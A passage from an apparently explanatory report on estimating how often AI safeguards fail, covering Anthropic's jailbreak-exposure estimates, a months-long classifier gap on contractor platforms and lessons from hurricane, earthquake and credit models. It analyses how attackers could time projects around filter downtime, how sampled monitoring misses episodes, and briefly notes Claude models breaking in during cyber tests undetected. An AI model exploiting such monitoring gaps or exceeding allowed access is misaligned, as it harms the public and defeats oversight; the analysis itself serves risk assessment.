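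Han and colleagues devised a way to choose the window without knowing the drift. Their algorithm compares the average over each window with the averages over all shorter ones. If the difference is larger than chance would explain, it treats the longer window as biased. In theory, the resulting estimate is nearly as accurate as if the best window had been known in advance. But with a handful of events, chance can explain almost any difference, so the algorithm would tend to keep old data it should reject.

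An assessor who knows the drift can correct for it instead of discarding data. If the rate has been rising steadily by 1 a year, the average over the last two years is 1 below the current rate, so the assessor can add 1. This correction depends on the trend having been steady.

### Giving old data less weight

A window treats every year as either fully relevant or irrelevant. Partial pooling is a compromise in which older data count for less. Suppose that the company recorded four failures in the four years before its quiet half-year. If a year of old data has weight w, the estimated rate is

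4w / (4w + 0.5)

Giving the four old years full weight (w = 1) yields 4 failures in 4.5 years, or 0.89 a year. At quarter weight (w = 0.25), the old years count as one year with one failure, so the estimate is 1/1.5, or 0.67 a year. Using only the recent half-year (w = 0), which had no failures, gives an estimate of 0.

The quarter-weight calculation is the same as using a gamma prior with α = 1 and β = 1. Partial pooling thus builds a prior from the system's own past, which avoids the choice between a flat prior and the Jeffreys prior that determined the answer when there was no other evidence. The analyst must instead judge how much weight to give the past. A quarter weight assumes that four years of the old system's operation are as informative about the present system as one year of the present system's operation.

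With records from many similar systems, a hierarchical Bayesian model can use how much the systems differ to estimate how much weight to give data from other systems. If filters at ten companies all fail at about the same rate, their data should get a lot of weight in an estimate for an eleventh. An assessor with only one company's record can't estimate the weight this way and has to justify it with other evidence, such as how much of the old filter's design remains in the new one.

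As long as the old data get some weight, the exact weight matters less than one might expect from the range of 0 to 0.89. The chance of at least one failure in the coming year is 59% with full pooling and 49% at quarter weight. If the old data get no weight, the chance falls to zero, which hardly anyone would believe after only six months without a failure.

### When averaging is defensible

An average over several years is a fair guide to the coming year if the periods are comparable, detection has stayed constant and no known change occurred between them. If the periods are only partly comparable, the assessor should give the older ones less weight and state how much less. Banks face similar questions when they estimate the long-run average default rates that capital rules require.

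Whether past years are comparable to the next depends on how much the system is used as well as on the system itself. If a chatbot had a million users in the earlier years and has ten million now, four failures in four years do not imply one failure in the next. If failures increase with use, the assessor should count them per million users or per million conversations. Some failures do not increase with use. For example, a configuration error might switch off a filter just as often in a quiet month as in a busy one.

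Changes in detection can make a constant failure rate appear to rise or fall. Suppose the true rate stays at four failures a year while better monitoring raises the share a company detects from a quarter to three quarters. The recorded rate will rise from one failure a year to three. An assessor who averaged the two periods would get a figure too low for both, and one who extrapolated the rise would wrongly predict more failures.

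A new model or a rebuilt filter is a known change to the system being measured. Anthropic replaces its main model often enough that even a one-year average mixes several models. The older data may still be useful for dangers that depend little on the model, such as staff turning off a filter by mistake. But for a danger that depends on what the model can do, such as breaking into computers, a record without incidents from a weaker predecessor is poor evidence and should get little weight.

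The assessor should ideally fix the weight before looking at the latest data, and publish the estimates that other weights would give. Fixing the weight in advance prevents a company that wants a low estimate from choosing whichever weight produces one. In the example above, the company could ignore the old failures and report zero. If the older years had had few failures and the last six months many, it could have argued for the longest possible average instead.

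### Testing for a change

Statistical tests can look for a change point, a date on which the rate jumped. The simplest compares the counts before and after a date chosen in advance. If the rate never changed, each of the company's four failures had a 4/4.5, or 89%, chance of falling in the first four years rather than the last half-year. The chance that all four fell in the first four years is 0.89^4, or 62%. The half-year without a failure is therefore unsurprising and gives no reason to think the safeguard has improved.

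Showing an improvement would take much more data. With four failures in four years, the company would have to go about four and a half years without another before the probability of such a gap under a constant rate fell below 5%. Or it would need to have had 26 failures in the first four years for a half-year gap to be that improbable.

The test is not much better at detecting deterioration. After four failures in four years, there would have to be three more in the next half-year for the increase to be significant at the 5% level. In that half-year, the test would detect a doubling of the rate to two a year only 8% of the time, and it would miss a quadrupling about two times in three. A company that waited for a significant result before discarding its old average could operate for months at four times the risk it was reporting.

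These calculations assume that the assessor chose the date beforehand. Someone who searches the record for the most likely date of a change will find apparent changes by chance, so a test that corrects for the search requires even stronger evidence. Han and colleagues also point out that change-point methods typically assume a small number of jumps, whereas conditions may shift a little in every period. If the rate rises gradually, there may be no single date for the test to find.

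When events are few, a test that finds no change in their rate is weak support for averaging over the whole record. If a company installed a new filter in March, it already knows that conditions changed, and it should treat the periods before and after separately whatever the test finds. The test is more useful for monitoring frequent events, such as blocked requests or minor policy violations, where thousands of cases can reveal a change within days. The assessor then has to argue that a change in the rate of minor violations is evidence about the rate of serious ones.

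### Events without precedent

All these methods estimate the rate of something that has happened, or at least of something the assessor knew to look for. The catastrophes that matter most may never have happened, and assessors may not know to look for them. Carpenter and colleagues call the tendency to treat the worst past event as the worst possible one the "Lucretius problem", a term they take from Nassim Nicholas Taleb. If an event has never happened, neither a longer window nor a record from similar systems helps.

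One approach divides catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have imagined and those nobody has yet thought of. One team writes detailed scenarios, which moves events out of the last category. A separate community of insurance underwriters then estimates how likely each scenario is and how much damage it would do. The process repeats with new scenarios, and the underwriters also update their estimates in response to real events.

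Insurers in the United States already do part of this for terrorism. A federal programme asked them to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta, although no such attack had ever happened. The scenario specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. Carpenter and colleagues sketch an AI equivalent, in which a terrorist uses a model to help make a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway. In the Atlanta exercise, insurers mainly had to estimate losses. An estimate of AI risk also needs a probability, which is harder to estimate for an event without precedent.

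An assessor who relies on history might miss much of the expected loss, which for each kind of event is its rate times its average severity. In an invented example, observed incidents happen once a year and cost $10 million each, while an imagined catastrophe has a rate of 1% a year and would cost $5 billion. The expected loss is $10 million a year from the observed incidents and $50 million a year from the imagined catastrophe, or $60 million in total. An analyst who does no systematic scenario work, and informally counts only a fifth of the imagined risk, would estimate $20 million.

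This is a good reason to write scenarios, but it does not prove the higher figure is right. Carpenter and colleagues measure the analyst's bias against the scenario-based estimate. If the underwriters' 1% should have been 0.01%, the imagined catastrophe adds only $0.5 million a year, and the analyst who left most of it out was much closer to the truth. The model includes random errors in the underwriters' loss figures but assumes they average zero, which nobody can check without an actual catastrophe.

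The paper addresses the possibility that a vivid scenario frightens people into overestimating a risk, perhaps enough for a regulator to prohibit or delay the use of AI. Partly for this reason, it separates the writers from the underwriters, who can then treat an alarming story sceptically and give it a very low probability. This works only if the underwriters are calmer than the writers. If both overestimate the danger, then in the model an analyst who ignored the scenario could do better.

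Scenario work also makes trends harder to interpret. Each newly imagined catastrophe raises the total estimate when someone adds it to the list, even if the danger has existed for years. A rise in the estimate could therefore mean that the world has become more dangerous or that people have thought of more scenarios. An assessor can tell the two apart by re-estimating last year's risk with this year's list.

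The model treats catastrophes as independent events, although its authors expect real attacks to come in clusters, for example after someone discovers a new exploit. Long quiet periods between bursts would then be normal, so six months without a failure would be weaker evidence of safety than the Poisson calculations suggest. A misaligned AI might also avoid the actions people had prepared for and choose one nobody had imagined. The scenario-based total leaves out such actions, and Carpenter and colleagues warn that analysts who have worked through many scenarios may underestimate the remaining risk.

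## Averaging over safeguard failures

A safeguard's unprotected fraction is the share of time it is not working. It depends on how often the safeguard fails and how long each failure lasts. A filter that fails six times a year for ten days each time is down for 60 days, or about one day in six.

Anthropic has published the clearest estimate of such a fraction. It expected highly effective, publicly known ways around its biological safeguards to be available for "1 day out of 5–10, or less", which is at most 37 to 73 days a year.

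### Where the figure came from

The figure comes from Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which accompanied the launch of stronger filters that May. These filters, called classifiers, are separate AI models that check users' questions and the main model's answers and block anything that would help someone make a weapon of mass destruction. The figure covers only jailbreaks that work on most questions in the field, leave the answers detailed and accurate, and turn up in an ordinary internet search. Anthropic considered these the most likely route for a terrorist because they were easy to find for most AI models without classifiers. The figure excludes other routes, such as a private jailbreak or a stolen copy of the model.

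Anthropic gave reasons for its estimate but no calculation. In a public challenge to get past earlier classifiers, 339 people succeeded on the first of eight questions, but only four got answers to all eight, after an average of 50 hours' work. Anthropic also expected few people to attempt jailbreaks, because the classifiers block a narrow range of uses and legitimate researchers can apply for exemptions. It expected to learn of new jailbreaks quickly, since it pays people who report them and hires firms to watch forums and black markets.

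Anthropic also thought it could often fix safeguard failures by adjusting its classifiers within one to ten days, though a fundamental weakness might take weeks to months. In one test, retraining a classifier on variations of known attacks cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, but deploying it could take days.

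This evidence makes a low figure plausible but does not determine the exact value. The challenge used questions about chemical weapons, and Anthropic warned that the smaller classifiers it deployed might be less robust. It also wrote that the risk of AI helping people to obtain such weapons could not be quantified from "solid real-world statistics". The estimate is best read as the judgement of the people who built the safeguard.

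### What the first nine months showed

In February 2026, Anthropic repeated the estimate and compared it with experience. It knew of no universal jailbreak that had become public since the launch in May 2025, and of no time in the past six months or more when a highly effective one was available. Investigators it hired found none in private forums either, but Anthropic could not tell whether none existed or the investigators had failed to get into the right places. Paid testers and outside experts did find private jailbreaks. Anthropic had fixed all but the most recent, though the fixes took longer than it had hoped, and it promised to discuss this again in its next report.

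Failures seemed rarer than Anthropic had feared, but they might last longer. By the rule of three, six months without a failure are compatible with up to six failures a year. At ten days each, six failures would leave 60 days unprotected, or one day in six, which is within Anthropic's range. Counting all nine months since the launch lowers the bound to four failures a year and 40 days, or one day in nine. But ten days is the slow end of the quick repairs Anthropic had planned. If repairs took 30 days, six failures would leave the filter down for about half the year. The record is consistent with "1 day out of 5–10, or less" but does not establish it.

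A clean record is also better evidence against short, frequent failures than against long, rare ones. Suppose the filter is really down 20% of the time. If failures last ten days on average, the filter works for an average of 40 days between them, and the chance of six months without a failure is

0.8 × e^(−182/40) = 0.8%

The 0.8 is the chance that the filter is working when the six months begin. If failures last 60 days on average, the filter works for an average of 240 days between them, and the same calculation gives a 37% chance of six months without a failure. Six months without a failure therefore almost rules out a filter that is down a fifth of the time in ten-day stretches, but is unsurprising if the filter is down for the same share of the time in two-month stretches.

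All these figures assume that Anthropic noticed every failure. If it noticed only half, six months with no noticed failures would be consistent with 12 failures a year. At ten days each, the safeguard would be down for 120 days a year, or about one day in three. With the invented hazard rates used earlier (2% a year while the safeguard is down and 0.1% while it works), the yearly risk is 0.29% if the safeguard is down one day in ten, 0.41% at one in six and 0.72% at one in three.

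The evidence about how much Anthropic would notice is mixed. By February it was offering up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and more than 100 people a month were trying to find one. It should soon notice a jailbreak that anyone can find with a search engine. But Anthropic had originally planned to run more powerful classifiers over past conversations, partly to measure how often people discovered jailbreaks. In February it said it had given this less emphasis because the results were not useful enough to act on. thezvi also took from the August 2026 report that the UK's AI Security Institute was much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources.

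### Why the average is not enough

The unprotected fraction does not measure how long each failure lasts, which matters if an attacker needs weeks or months of help, as Anthropic expects.

Three hypothetical filters are each down for 60 days in an average year. The first fails six times a year for an average of ten days, the second twice a year for an average of 30 days, and the third three times in five years for an average of 100 days. An attacker's project takes 30 days and needs the filter to be down throughout. The attacker could start at any time in the first ten days of a 40-day failure, but a 20-day failure would be too short for the project.

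The answer depends on how much the failures vary in length. A common assumption is that their durations follow an exponential distribution, in which a failure that has already lasted a month is no closer to its end than one that began today. With failures averaging m days, the expected number of starting days in a year for a project of L days is then

60 × e^(−L/m)

For the 30-day project, this gives about 3, 22 and 44 days. The table adds other project lengths.

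| Pattern of failure | One-day project | One-week project | 30-day project | 90-day project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 a year, averaging 10 days | 54 | 30 | 3 | Under 0.1 |
| 2 a year, averaging 30 days | 58 | 48 | 22 | 3 |
| 0.6 a year, averaging 100 days | 59 | 56 | 44 | 24 |

If the attacker needs only a day's help, the pattern of failures hardly matters, and the fraction of time unprotected is a good measure of the danger. For a 30-day project, the filter with rare, long failures has almost fifteen times as many possible starting days as the one with frequent, short failures.

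Even the average duration can mislead. If every failure lasted as long as the average, a 30-day project could never finish with time to spare under the filters with ten-day and 30-day failures, while the filter with 100-day failures would still have 42 starting days. A mixture of quick and slow repairs, which Anthropic's plans anticipate, increases the number of starting days. If five of six failures last four days and the sixth lasts 40, the average is still ten days, but the sixth alone has ten starting days instead of the three in the table. To judge the danger of a sustained project, an assessor needs the length of every failure, especially the longest.

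### Attackers who wait and help that lasts

The table's figures apply to an attacker who starts on a random day without knowing whether the filter works. An attacker could instead watch for a failure and start as soon as one begins. Success would then depend on whether at least one failure during the year lasts 30 days or more.

| Pattern of failure | Starts on a random day | Waits up to a year for a failure |
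|---|---|---|
| 6 a year, averaging 10 days | 0.8% | 26% |
| 2 a year, averaging 30 days | 6% | 52% |
| 0.6 a year, averaging 100 days | 12% | 36% |

These chances cover only whether the filter stays down long enough, not whether the attacker could make a weapon. Waiting helps most when failures are short and frequent, because the attacker gets many chances at an unusually long one. All three filters are down 16% of the time, which is higher than the random attacker's chance in every row and lower than the waiting attacker's.

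An attacker waiting for a safeguard to fail could easily find a public jailbreak, but so could Anthropic. An outsider is much less likely to notice that a filter has stopped running on an internal system. People certainly try to misuse the models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and biological misuse is one of its seven categories. The report does not show how many people who attempt misuse would wait for a safeguard to fail.

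In practice, answers obtained during a failure remain useful after it ends, so the earlier assumption that the attacker must start again after each repair may be too strict. If the attacker can save the answers and continue during the next failure, a 30-day project needs only 30 unprotected days in total, however they are divided. With 60 unprotected days a year, spread over short, frequent failures, the project takes about six months on average. The unprotected fraction is then a reasonable guide again. If failures are rare, however, the attacker may wait much longer. With an average of 0.6 failures a year, 55% of years have no new failure.

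The fraction also works reasonably well if an attacker could get a complete plan in one sitting, which Anthropic has not ruled out. An assessor therefore has to say what kind of help the attacker needs before deciding whether one day in ten is an acceptable average.

An attacker who needs help for a long time also gives the company more chances to catch them. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic is moving towards keeping data for 30 days on its most capable models, because the separate requests in a weapons project may look harmless until someone reads them together. This protection can still work when the filter fails, as long as the logging has not failed too.

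### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic's August 2026 report was its first full report after the promise to revisit repair times. thezvi found that its discussion of classifiers mostly repeated earlier reports, but the report also described a new example of a long-lasting failure of another kind.

From May 2025 to April 2026, the blocking classifiers did not run on traffic from the platforms where contractors talk to Claude models and rate their answers. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the recording of suspicious traffic, so no record reached the staff who might have noticed the problem.

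Anthropic had already addressed such failures in a footnote to its "1 day out of 5–10" estimate. It expected periods when the classifiers were down and harmful questions got answers to be rare, but it would consider them "somewhat akin to (although worse than)" periods with a universal jailbreak available. By that standard, the contractors' platforms were unprotected for the whole eleven months, even though the failure did not affect ordinary customers.

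An average can include a partial failure by weighting it by the share of use it affected. If contractors accounted for 2% of use (an invented figure), eleven months of failure for them would count as about seven days of failure for everyone. But this assumes that a contractor is no more likely to be an attacker than anyone else. Many of the outside vendors that hired the contractors had no screening that could stop even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic worries about. Anthropic thought such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of these vendors, for example as a red-teamer, someone paid to try to make the model misbehave. An attacker who knew about the gap would have had good reason to apply.

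Anthropic's routine checks also missed the gap. In February Anthropic described regular tests that sent the same prompts to its own service and to those of Amazon and Google, to confirm that all three blocked the same content. The tests did not cover the contractors' platforms, and Anthropic later acknowledged that it had not considered those platforms as a source of risk in its February report. If a company measures the unprotected fraction only on its known systems, the result excludes any systems it forgot to check.

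### What the review found

After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent through the platforms during those months. According to The Next Web, the model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming conversations. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

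This is fairly good evidence that contractors did not openly misuse the models on a large scale. It is weaker evidence for red-teamers, because their job is to ask harmful questions and an attacker would be hardest to spot among them. Staff read only 30 of those 378 conversations. Even if none of the 30 was concerning, up to about a tenth of the rest could be, by the rule of three. The argument from short conversations also depends on Anthropic's assumption that an attacker needs sustained help.

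The review also provides a rare record of what people did while a safeguard was down, which can help estimate the hazard during such failures for a long-run average. If all 50,000 people had access for the full eleven months and the review missed nothing, the upper bound on clearly concerning misuse would be about one case per 15,000 people per year. At that rate, a service with ten million users could have 650 cases a year. The contractors were there to do a job, and most presumably did not know that the filters were off, so their behaviour may be a poor guide to that of people who go looking for a failure.

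### How a late discovery changes the estimates

An undetected failure makes a current-state estimate wrong from the start. With the invented rates, an assessor who examined the contractors' platforms in February 2026 and believed the filters were running would have put the hazard at 0.1% a year when it was 2%. Anthropic has since revised its February rating for this danger from "very low" to "low".

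Repairing the failure does not bring the estimate all the way back to 0.1%, because the discovery is evidence that other failures may still be open. Anthropic itself said that it now thought other, similar problems more likely. If the assessor gives a 5% chance that another such failure is under way, the current-state estimate becomes

0.05 × 2% + 0.95 × 0.1% = 0.195% a year

A small chance of an unknown failure thus nearly doubles the estimate.

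A late discovery can change a long-run estimate even more, because one long failure can outweigh many short ones. Suppose a company has recorded four failures of ten days each in two years, so its filter was down 5.5% of the time. It then discovers that another failure in the same two years affected all its users for eleven months. The filter's downtime rises to 51% and the average failure from ten days to 75, which makes the failures far more useful to an attacker whose project takes 30 days. If the hidden failure had affected only 2% of use, downtime weighted by use would rise only to 6.4%. The assessor would then have to decide whether attackers could have concentrated in that 2%.

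Hidden failures also tend to be long, since nobody repairs a failure they haven't noticed. A company that notices and fixes three ten-day failures a year loses 30 days to them, while one hidden eleven-month failure every ten years adds an average of 33 days a year. The upper figure of one day in three assumes that missed failures also end after ten days, so it is too low for a company that notices only half its failures. If the missed failures lasted 100 days each, the filter would be down about 84% of the time, allowing for overlaps. That is an extreme case rather than a forecast, but six clean months cannot rule it out.

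A safeguard is down for as long as it takes to notice the failure and then repair it. Anthropic's target of one to ten days covers only the repair. In another incident that The Next Web describes, a few contractors exploited a flaw to access models outside their assigned work. One was Claude Mythos Preview, which was available to them without biological filters for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes, so almost all the unprotected time had passed before anyone at the company knew of the failure.

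Break-ins by Claude models during cybersecurity tests also went undetected for months, although they involved a different danger. A letter to Anthropic from the office of Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, notes that the earliest incident the company had reported happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In August, Anthropic (2026) identified an earlier incident, from January, that had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

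Monitoring only a sample of traffic makes such delays more likely. According to ai.rud.is, the incidents behind Anthropic's higher misalignment rating all occurred in traffic where its monitors checked only 0.2%. If a harmful episode produces 100 exchanges and each has an independent 0.2% chance of being checked, the chance that at least one is checked is 18%. For an episode of 1,000 exchanges, the chance is 86%, but the monitor may still fail to flag the exchanges it checks.

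## How earthquake, hurricane and credit models handled the choice

Insurers, seismologists and bankers had to choose between current and long-run estimates well before AI developers did. They had more data, and two of the three groups made forecasts for stated periods that anyone could later check.

### A five-year rate for hurricanes

Insurers price policies with catastrophe models, which simulate thousands of possible storms. Until 2005 the modelling companies usually took the frequency of hurricanes from the average since about 1900, which was 1.7 US landfalls a year, including 0.7 by major hurricanes (those with winds of at least 111 mph). But the rate can stay above or below that average for a decade or more. *Atlantic basin, U.S. and Caribbean landfall activity rates over the 2006–2010 period* (Lonfat, Boissonnade and Muir-Wood, 2007) reports 1.2 landfalls a year from 1970 to 1994 and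 2.2 a year over the next twelve years. The 2004 and 2005 seasons alone cost insurers more than $80 billion, according to the modeller Karen Clark in Risk Management (2009), a magazine for actuaries.

In 2006 AIR Worldwide, EQECAT and Risk Management Solutions (RMS), where Lonfat and his co-authors worked, began to offer hurricane rates for the next five years only. RMS had considered single-season forecasts but thought them too volatile for setting prices. Some forecasters expected more than two major hurricanes to hit the United States in 2006, nearly four times the long-run rate, but no hurricane hit. Five years covered most insurers' plans and roughly one cycle of El Niño, a warming of the Pacific that tends to suppress Atlantic hurricanes. Scientists expected the active hurricane phase to continue for 10 to 15 years, longer than the five-year period, so a current rate was the natural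 choice.

To set the rate, RMS brought together four hurricane scientists in October 2005. For the Atlantic as a whole, they gave 90% of the weight to the years since 1995 and 10% to the average since 1950. This produced a rate of 3.9 major hurricanes a year, compared with 2.7 in the long run.

Landfalls were harder to predict. Each scientist judged how likely the landfall rate was to exceed various levels, and RMS averaged the results to get 2.1 landfalls a year, 0.9 of them major. The recent average was 2.4 and the long-run average was 1.7, so the scientists in effect gave recent years a weight of about 57%. As a check, RMS multiplied the 3.9 major hurricanes a year by 27%, the share of major hurricanes since 1950 that were still major when they struck the US coast. This gave about one a year, but the share had been only about 10% from 1995 to 2003.

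The four scientists' estimates differed by only about 10% for all hurricanes and less than 5% for major ones. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all four had seen the same eleven active years.

Major hurricanes cause most of the damage, so a modest change in frequency had a large effect on prices. According to Clark, expected annual losses rose 40% nationwide in the RMS model. AIR's increase was also 40% at first, and EQECAT's increases were between 35% and 37%.

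### What happened from 2006 to 2010

Pielke's *United States hurricane landfalls and damages* (2009) compared the RMS forecast with the first three seasons. Bernews' *Re/Insurer Hurricane Model Questioned* (2011) reported Clark's comparison of losses over all five seasons. The landfall forecasts in the table are RMS's published annual rates multiplied by three.

| Measure | Long-run average | RMS forecast | Actual |
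|---|---|---|---|
| Landfalls, 2006–2008 | 5.1 | 6.3 | 4 |
| Major landfalls, 2006–2008 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Insured losses, 2006–2010 | $50 billion | $67 billion | $15 billion |

Pielke calculated that the forecast could still prove more accurate than the long-run average if seven more hurricanes made landfall in 2009 and 2010, five of them major. None made landfall in 2010, so all seven would have had to come in 2009, and no season from 1900 to 2008 had more than six.

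The long-run average therefore came closer, but this is weak evidence that it was the better estimate. Three seasons would bring four or fewer landfalls 25% of the time if the true rate was 2.1 a year, and 42% of the time if it was 1.7. A statistical test at the 5% level would need about 70 years of landfalls to have an 80% chance of telling the two rates apart. Pielke likewise thought it would take many decades to show that any such forecast was better than luck. He pointed out that modellers had published so many different forecasts that some were bound to do well by chance.

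The losses look more damning, but they are even harder to interpret. Clark did not have loss forecasts from the companies, so she applied their percentage increases to an assumed average of $10 billion a year. In Pielke's data, which include uninsured damage, annual losses average $11.3 billion, but the median is only $1.2 billion. A few very bad years account for much of the total, so one more bad storm could also have reversed the comparison.

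The companies defended themselves in PropertyCasualty360 (2011). RMS said its model estimated an average over many five-year periods and did not predict the number of landfalls in any one of them. This is correct, but it makes the forecast almost impossible to test, since RMS issued a new one every year. Pielke noted that the latest forecast already implied different rates for some of the same years. David Smith of EQECAT objected to the starting date. Losses had averaged about $3 billion a year since 2006 but about $15 billion a year since 2004, and the second figure was higher than the models predicted. But starting in 2004 would test the forecast partly on the 2004 and 2005 seasons, which were the reason for the new rates.

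The scientists were at least right that the Atlantic would stay active. The 2010 season had 12 hurricanes, one of the highest totals on record, but none of them reached the United States as a hurricane. Pielke found that the number of named storms explained only about a fifth of the variation in landfalls. Much of the long-term increase in activity had occurred in the far east of the Atlantic, where storms seldom threaten the US coast. Even a perfect forecast of the number of storms, with a fixed share assumed to make landfall, would have beaten the long-run average in only five of nine years.

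A long-run average can also badly underestimate the danger if the analyst misses a change in conditions. Lonfat and colleagues warned of this, citing a forecast from 2000, derived from the historical record, that gave less than a 3% chance of 15 or more US hurricane landfalls in five years.

### How regulators and modellers responded

Florida reviews the models that insurers use to justify home insurance rates. RMS withdrew its five-year model from this review in 2007, after inspectors told the company the model did not meet the state's standards. According to Claims Journal (2007), the inspectors had doubts about how RMS had chosen its experts and about some of the questions it asked them. They could not verify that the method was acceptable. Florida then approved a version that used a straight average since 1900, as the state's standards required (PropertyCasualty360, 2007). Georgia also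 rejected the five-year models.

Consumer groups complained that the new rates led to unjustified increases in premiums. Pielke observed that those increases benefited many of RMS's clients. This is a good reason not to let the companies choose the time assumption by themselves, though it doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. Florida's rule also had a drawback, because premiums based on a century of storms would have been too low for the years ahead if the danger had risen, as RMS maintained.

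The companies gradually moved their estimates closer to the long-run average. AIR stopped forecasting sea temperatures in 2007 and cut its increase in expected losses to 16%. RMS reduced its increase to 25% in 2009. Bernews cited a Florida newspaper's finding that two of the original four scientists no longer supported the estimates they had helped produce.

RMS also changed its method. In October 2006 it convened a larger panel of seven scientists, and *Interannual Predictions of Landfalling Atlantic Hurricanes* describes a procedure in which experts weighed the predictions of many statistical models instead of agreeing on a rate themselves. In a presentation to actuaries, RMS (2018) described averaging 13 models, with more weight for those that best reproduced past activity. Such weights are easier to check, although a model can fit the past well and still predict badly.

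By 2017, the five-year and long-run estimates had nearly converged for the largest losses. After an update, RMS (2017) put the loss expected once in 250 years only about 1% higher in the five-year estimate than in the long-run one. Moody's, which now owns RMS, has continued to offer insurers both sets of rates.

### Earthquakes and the time since the last one

The simplest earthquake model uses a constant rate. If a fault produces a large earthquake every 25 years on average, the chance of one in the next five years is 1 − e^(−5/25), or 18%, no matter when the last one happened. The US Geological Survey's *Time-Dependent Earthquake Probability Maps* describes such estimates as reasonable for building codes and other long-term precautions. A building will stand for decades, so its designer has little use for a rate that applies only this year.

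A renewal model takes account of the time since the last earthquake. The physical idea, called elastic rebound, is that an earthquake releases stress that then takes years to build up again. If S(t) is the chance that the gap between earthquakes lasts longer than t years, and t years have already passed, the chance of an earthquake in the next five is

P = 1 − S(t + 5) / S(t)

The table applies this to an invented fault where the gaps between earthquakes follow a gamma distribution with a mean of 25 years and a standard deviation of 12.5 years.

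| Years since the last earthquake | Constant rate | Renewal model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 1% |
| 25 | 18% | 32% |
| 40 | 18% | 40% |

The two models predict the same number of earthquakes on the fault over many centuries but give different forecasts for the next five years. The renewal model's forecast is better only if the gaps between earthquakes are fairly regular.

Seismologists tested that condition at Parkfield, a town on California's San Andreas fault. Moderate earthquakes had struck there at fairly regular intervals, and in 1985 scientists forecast another for around 1988. It came on September 28, 2004, with a magnitude of 6.0. *Comparison with the forecast*, published by the earthquake-monitoring network CISN, concluded that the earthquake had met some parts of the forecast but not others.

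A delay of 16 years counts more heavily against a forecast the more regular the forecaster thought the earthquakes were. On the invented fault, the equivalent is a gap of at least 41 years, which has a 19% chance under the constant-rate model and an 11% chance under the renewal model in the table. If the gaps followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of only five years, the chance would be less than one in 1,000. A forecaster who had assumed such regularity should have abandoned that assumption well before the earthquake arrived.

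*The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes* is more critical. It argues that the forecast was too vague to count as a prediction and that an earthquake fitting its general description was reasonably likely by chance. The forecast relied on the theory that a stretch of fault repeatedly produces similar earthquakes, which had also failed in comprehensive tests. Later versions of the theory have more adjustable parameters, which makes them harder to prove wrong. Short-term prediction from warning signs, which depends even more on current conditions, also did poorly at Parkfield. *Implications for prediction and hazard assessment from the 2004 Parkfield earthquake* (Bakun, Aagaard and colleagues, 2005) reports that there were no obvious warning signs before the earthquake and concludes that reliable short-term prediction was not yet achievable.

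California's official earthquake forecast, UCERF3, includes both kinds of model. In *Long-Term Time-Dependent Probabilities for the Third Uniform California Earthquake Rupture Forecast (UCERF3)*, Field, Biasi and colleagues (2015) started with constant rates and used renewal models to adjust them for the time since each fault last ruptured. They represented their uncertainty with a logic tree, in which each branch is a weighted set of assumptions.

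For some faults, nobody knows the date of the last earthquake, so the forecast uses the length of time for which people would have recorded one. This can be almost as informative as the date. If we knew only that the invented fault had not ruptured for at least 40 years, the five-year probability would be 42%, close to the 40% for a fault that ruptured exactly 40 years ago.

Another part of UCERF3 covers aftershocks, which make earthquakes more likely for a while after a large one. *A Synoptic view of the third uniform California earthquake rupture forecast (UCERF3)* reports that the combined model gives consistent probabilities for periods from less than an hour to more than a century. It also reports that the data rule out short-term forecasts without elastic rebound, so Parkfield was no reason to abandon elastic rebound. The California Department of Conservation's public summary, *UCERF3*,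 uses a 30-year horizon, the typical length of a mortgage. Field and colleagues warn that the probability of a large earthquake may be a poor guide to other measures of hazard or loss, and that users should judge case by case whether the model suits their purpose.

### Two default probabilities for one loan

Banks estimate the probability that a borrower will default. A "through-the-cycle" probability averages over good and bad economic years, while a "point-in-time" probability reflects current conditions.

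Suppose that borrowers of a certain kind default at a rate of 1% in a normal year and 6% in a recession, and that one year in five is a recession. The through-the-cycle probability is

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 6% = 2%

A recession has just begun, and the bank thinks there is a 70% chance that it will last through the coming year. If it ends at once, defaults will return to 1%. The point-in-time probability for the year is then

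0.7 × 6% + 0.3 × 1% = 4.5%

The bank needs both figures. It uses the long-run figure of 2% to calculate its required capital, which absorbs unexpected losses. The Basel rules, the international standards for bank capital, require banks that use their own default estimates to base them on long-run averages of yearly default rates. If the capital requirement followed current conditions, it would fall in a boom and rise sharply in a recession, when capital is hardest to raise. Banks might then cut lending and make the recession worse.

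The accounting standard IFRS 9 is instead meant to show investors the losses that a bank now expects. Under the standard it replaced, banks generally waited for evidence of a loss before recording it, and critics said this made them recognize losses too late in the 2008 financial crisis. Estimates under IFRS 9 must reflect past events, current conditions and reasonable forecasts. If a bank would lose 40% of a $100,000 loan in a default, its expected loss for the year is $1,800 at a default probability of 4.5%, compared with $800 at the long-run rate of 2%.

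A strict current-state estimate would hold the recession fixed, giving a probability of 6% and an expected loss of $2,400, but IFRS 9 requires the bank to consider that the recession might end. The bank normally sets aside money for losses from defaults expected in the next 12 months. Once a loan has become significantly riskier than when the bank made it, the bank must cover expected losses over the loan's remaining life.

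The two sets of rules also treat limited data differently. The Basel rules require a bank to add a margin of conservatism to its estimates, and a larger one if the data are poor. IFRS 9 requires an unbiased estimate, so a bank should not inflate its expected losses for safety. A developer with six months of data on a safeguard could likewise use a conservative figure, such as the rule-of-three bound, to set a safety limit, and a posterior mean to estimate the expected number of failures.

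### What carries over to AI

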